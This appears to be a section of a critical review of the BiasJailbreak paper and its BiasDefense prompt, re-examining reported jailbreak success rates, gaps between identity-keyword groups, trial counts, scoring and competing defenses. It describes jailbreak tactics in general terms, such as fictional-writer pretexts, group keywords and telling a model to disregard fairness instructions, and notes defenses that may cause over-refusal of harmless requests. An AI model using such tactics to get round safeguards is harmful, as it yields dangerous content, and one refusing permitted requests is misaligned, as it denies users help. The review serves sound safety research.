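Scoring could explain part of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to catch soft refusals that phrase matching can miss. Models seem to refuse some people more softly than others. GPT-4o flatly refused 62.7% of the time when the request was for a White person to joke about a Black person. With the roles reversed, it flatly refused 25.0% of the time and offered a substitute joke 47.5% of the time. If replies to requests for harmful fiction follow the same pattern, BiasJailbreak's gaps would look larger than they are.

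The requests also differ. BiasJailbreak always presents the user as a writer of fiction, and a marginalized writer may seem to have a literary reason to write about crime or violence. Li and colleagues' personas asked for information directly, without a fictional framing. Their biographies also contained names, origins and occupations, any of which could affect the model more than the group label. A researcher could test whether these differences matter by putting the same keywords into both kinds of request on one model, with one judge.

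*Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared training stages and found that pretrained base models were often more susceptible than fine-tuned ones to attacks designed to draw out biased text. This suggests that later training makes models less likely to produce such text. But the paper tested whether an attacker can get prejudiced content out of a model, not whether the model treats users differently according to the group they claim. Safety training could reduce the first problem and still cause the second.

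Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits stay fairly stable across sizes and generations within a model family such as Llama or Qwen. They take this as a sign that training after pretraining matters more than a model's architecture. But models in one family often share much of their pretraining data too. With so few generations to compare, the differences between families were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts).

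A better experiment would start with one base model and give its copies different safety training. One copy would learn to refuse harmful requests from examples that never mention social groups. Another would train on the same number of examples, but some would involve groups, such as refusals to insult them. Comparing an existing chatbot with its base model would be easier, but the base model would probably comply with nearly every request, so its refusal rates could hardly differ between groups. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because Chang and colleagues found that separately trained models can differ in which jailbreaks work on them.

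They would then send every copy the same harmful requests in four versions, with a marginalized keyword, a privileged keyword, a neutral adjective or no keyword, and vary the target identity separately. The judges would not see the keywords. If Lee and Seong are right, the gap between marginalized and privileged users should be clearly larger in the copies whose safety examples involved social groups. If it is just as large in the other copies, the bias more likely comes from pretraining. Running the tests with and without a system prompt would show how much the prompt contributes to the gap.

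## BiasDefense, the proposed prompt-based defense

BiasDefense is text that a developer adds to a prompt so that the model treats social groups fairly. It has two parts, a system prompt before the conversation and a suffix after the user's request. Lee and Seong say they took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, in which asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers without retraining.

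BiasDefense needs no second model, because the model that writes the answer also reads the added text. Lee and Seong present this as its advantage over guard models, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs for harmful content, whoever is asking. A fairness instruction, by contrast, should remove only the extra leniency that a marginalized keyword brings, which is about four points on Llama 2.

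### Closing the gap and lowering harm

Lee and Seong tested BiasDefense on three models. The table gives jailbreak success rates in percent before and after they added it, with the gap in percentage points and the mean of the two groups.

| Model | Marginalized | Privileged | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.1 → 17.1 | 19.3 → 14.3 | 8.8 → 2.9 | 23.7 → 15.7 |
| Phi-mini | 43.9 → 42.1 | 38.3 → 40.8 | 5.6 → 1.3 | 41.1 → 41.4 |
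| Qwen2 | 19.7 → 17.5 | 16.7 → 19.0 | 3.0 → −1.5 | 18.2 → 18.3 |

The gap and the mean measure different things. A developer could close the gap by letting the model answer every harmful request, which would be fair but would make the model much more dangerous.

On Llama 2 both numbers fell. On Phi-mini and Qwen2 the mean rose slightly, so these models gave about as many harmful answers as before but distributed them differently. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap on those two models came from privileged keywords succeeding more often. On Qwen2 the gap reversed, and privileged keywords now had the higher rate. Lee and Seong print that gap as 1.5 points without the minus sign, which makes the bias appear to have halved.

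BiasJailbreak anticipates the objection that a higher success rate for the privileged group makes a model more dangerous. It responds that the smaller gap between groups shows less bias and that the overall average fell. The average across all three models did fall, from 27.7% to 25.1%, but Llama 2 accounts for the whole drop. The paper also says that both groups' rates decreased on Llama 2 and Qwen2, although its table shows Qwen2's privileged rate going up. The Decoder reported that the defense could significantly reduce success rates for both groups, but that is true of only one of these three models, Llama 2.

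The baseline prompt helps explain the split. With BiasDefense, both of Phi-mini's rates ended up within about a point of its 41.0% baseline, and both of Qwen2's ended up within two points of its 17.0% baseline. These two models answered roughly as if the user had never mentioned a group, which is what a fairness instruction should achieve. Llama 2's rates both fell far below its baseline, so the added text probably made that model more cautious in general. Lee and Seong don't report running the baseline prompt with BiasDefense, which would have tested this explanation. They also don't report a control with neutral text of similar length, which would show whether any added text has this effect.

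### Different words before and after

Another problem is that the figures from before and after the defense probably come from different sets of words for Phi-mini, Llama 2 and Qwen2, judging by the decimals in the published rates. If each keyword was tested with 100 requests, Phi-mini's rates fit 700 trials before the defense and 1,200 after it, with 505 and 489 successes. The first test therefore probably used only seven of the model's 12 keyword pairs, and the second used all 12. Llama 2's rates fit 900 trials before and 700 after. Qwen2's rates fit 700 trials before the defense but not after it.

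Llama 2's word-by-word results suggest how much this could matter. Leaving out any two of its nine pairs would move a group's average by at most about two points, too little to explain falls of 11 and 5 points. But dropping the two pairs with the largest differences, "transgender"/"straight" and "Native American"/"white", would narrow the gap between the groups by about 2.5 points even without the defense, compared with the total narrowing of 5.9 points.

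The changes in the gap could also be due to chance. If the trials are treated as independent, the gap changed by about 2.1 standard errors on Llama 2, 1.3 on Phi-mini and between one and two on Qwen2, while Llama 2's mean fell by nearly six standard errors. The evidence that BiasDefense made Llama 2 refuse more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes models less biased.

### The two parts separately

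Lee and Seong also tried each part alone on Llama 2.

| Added text | Marginalized | Privileged | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 19.3 | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| System prompt only | 25.6 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Suffix only | 23.7 | 27.3 | −3.7 | 25.5 |
| Both | 17.1 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 15.7 |

The system prompt lowered both rates by about 2.5 points and did not change the gap between them. The suffix reversed the gap and made the model less safe on average, because the rate for privileged groups rose by eight points. That increase is almost as large as the original gap, though Lee and Seong call it slight.

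The full defense lowered the mean by eight points, although the separate effects of its two parts add up to less than one. The parts may reinforce each other, for instance if the suffix makes the model more likely to follow an instruction earlier in the prompt. But the suffix-only rates are consistent with just 300 trials, or three keywords per group, and the privileged words on Llama 2's list differ so much that the choice of three could shift the average by several points. Lee and Seong don't say which keywords they used, and they report no repeated runs for this test.

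### Other defense prompts

BiasDefense had the lowest jailbreak success rates of the four defense prompts that Lee and Seong compared on Llama 2. Self-reminder tells the model to behave responsibly. Goal prioritization tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) searches by computer for a protective suffix, much as some attacks search for a harmful one. The last column gives the smallest number of trials that could produce the reported decimals, again with 100 requests per keyword.

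| Defense | Marginalized | Privileged | Gap | Probable trials per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 19.3 | 8.8 | 900 |
| BiasDefense | 17.1 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 700 |
| Goal prioritization | 20.6 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 700 |
| Self-reminder | 33.7 | 27.3 | 6.3 | 300 |
| RPO | 56.0 | 49.8 | 6.3 | 400 |

Goal prioritization performs nearly as well as BiasDefense. With 700 trials on each side, BiasDefense prevented 24 more successful jailbreaks than goal prioritization with marginalized keywords and 4 more with privileged ones, and both differences could be due to chance. Goal prioritization doesn't specifically address social groups, yet it narrowed the gap between the two keyword groups by three points, so a general safety instruction may account for part of BiasDefense's effect.

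Surprisingly, two published defenses made things worse, and the scoring may be part of the reason. A reminder to be responsible might lead a model to write tame stories more often, and refusal-phrase matching counts those as jailbreaks. There is a more specific reason to suspect the scoring of RPO. When Lee and Seong added the RPO suffix to multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o's score dropped from 88.3% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. A suffix that disrupts ordinary answers that badly could also make the model respond to harmful requests with irrelevant text, which would count as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase.

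The scoring could also flatter BiasDefense, if the added text only makes a model apologize before it writes the story anyway.

### What it costs

Adding BiasDefense increased the running time of a test by 2.4%, from 21.9 to 22.4 seconds. Checking with Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, instead increased it by 44.6%, to 31.7 seconds. But Lee and Seong used a guard model with eight billion parameters and a chat model with one billion. If the chat model were as large as the guard and took eight times as long to answer, the same check would add only about 6%.

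The comparison also measures only time. Lee and Seong don't report how many BiasJailbreak prompts Llama Guard would have stopped, so a developer can't tell how much protection the extra ten seconds would add. A guard that reads the finished story has one clear advantage, because it can check the text without the prompt's description of the writer as "poor" or "rich".

Lee and Seong tested whether the defense makes models worse at ordinary work using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. On four of those subjects, GPT-4o scored 88.3% without a defense, 86.9% with the full BiasDefense and 88.7% with its system prompt alone. The four subjects together have fewer than 600 questions, so a drop of 1.4 points is roughly eight questions. Flan-T5, an older and much weaker Google model, scored 29.5% without a defense, 26.5% with the full defense and 29.6% with the system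 prompt alone.

Lee and Seong suggest using the system prompt alone when a developer wants the least effect on normal tasks. On Llama 2, however, this version of BiasDefense did not reduce the gap, which stayed at 8.7 points.

Lee and Seong also used different models to measure the defense's effects on exam scores and on jailbreaks. They used GPT-4o and Flan-T5 for the exams, and Llama 2, Phi-mini and Qwen2 for the jailbreak tests. They give no jailbreak results with the defense for GPT-4o, which had the largest gap of any model in the paper.

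### Harmless requests and determined attackers

An exam score is weak evidence of whether a defense makes a chatbot refuse people it should help. A model can answer every sociology question correctly and still refuse a disabled writer's request for a crime story. JailbreakBench's harmless requests would have been a suitable test, but Lee and Seong report no results on them.

In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 labeled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased, although it was good at spotting real bias on a standard benchmark. A model that so often mislabels content as biased might respond to a fairness instruction by refusing more requests of every kind, which would fit the way both of Llama 2's rates fell below the baseline. The paper also found that some benchmarks lead models to give evasive answers that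 ignore the question, which can make a debiasing prompt look more successful than it is.

Other researchers do test for this. In *Evolving Robust Defenses*, Kaška compared jailbreak defenses, including goal prioritization and Llama Guard, on 33 open-weight models and 22 types of attack. His combined score rewards a defense both for weakening harmful answers and for preserving useful answers to harmless prompts, so a defense can't score well just by making the model refuse.

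Lee and Seong also didn't test BiasDefense against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could leave out the group word, change the fictional pretext, or tell the model to disregard any later remarks about fairness. A stronger attack in the paper combines marginalized keywords with Adaptive Attacks and succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2. It would have been a good test, but Lee and Seong don't report trying BiasDefense against it.

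### Fairness instructions in realistic tasks

BiasJailbreak's prompts are very short, while real conversations give a model much more to react to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how well fairness instructions work when the surrounding text is longer and more realistic. They asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, using applications that were identical except for the candidates' race and gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to detailed principles for fair hiring.

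In simple prompts the instructions worked, and the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where bias appeared, it always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

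That direction matches the one in BiasJailbreak, even though the models had instructions to ignore race and gender. The result shows that a fairness prompt can pass a simple test and then stop working when someone adds a paragraph of ordinary context, and Lee and Seong's test is very simple. It doesn't show that BiasDefense would fail, because choosing applicants is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

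Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White universities. The models still became biased, so an instruction tested only on explicit labels like "black" may not work when users reveal who they are in other ways. The models also gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that differed by race, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. To check a defense, a developer would have to compare outcomes across matched prompts, as BiasJailbreak does.

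Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal activity while it ran. They averaged the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, over prompts about each of two groups. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks the attribute. For any new activation v, they then replace its position along u with the midpoint b between the two groups:

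v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Everything else about v stays the same, but the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. The bias usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, even in the realistic prompts. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by between 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

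Other recent methods also use prompts. *DeFrame* (2026) builds on the observation that a model's fairness changes with how a question is framed. It has the model consider an alternative framing, write fairness guidelines and revise its first answer. In image generation, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) identifies system prompts as a main cause of demographic bias and has the model write a new, fairness-aware one for each request. Both methods are slower than BiasDefense because the model has to generate additional text each time.

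Applying Karvonen and Marks's edit to BiasJailbreak would take more than their two directions for race and gender, because GPT-4o's list alone has 46 pairs, on subjects as varied as housing and internet access. Even a perfect edit would only bring each group's rate to the baseline, and GPT-4o's baseline is a 46% success rate for the plain fiction request.
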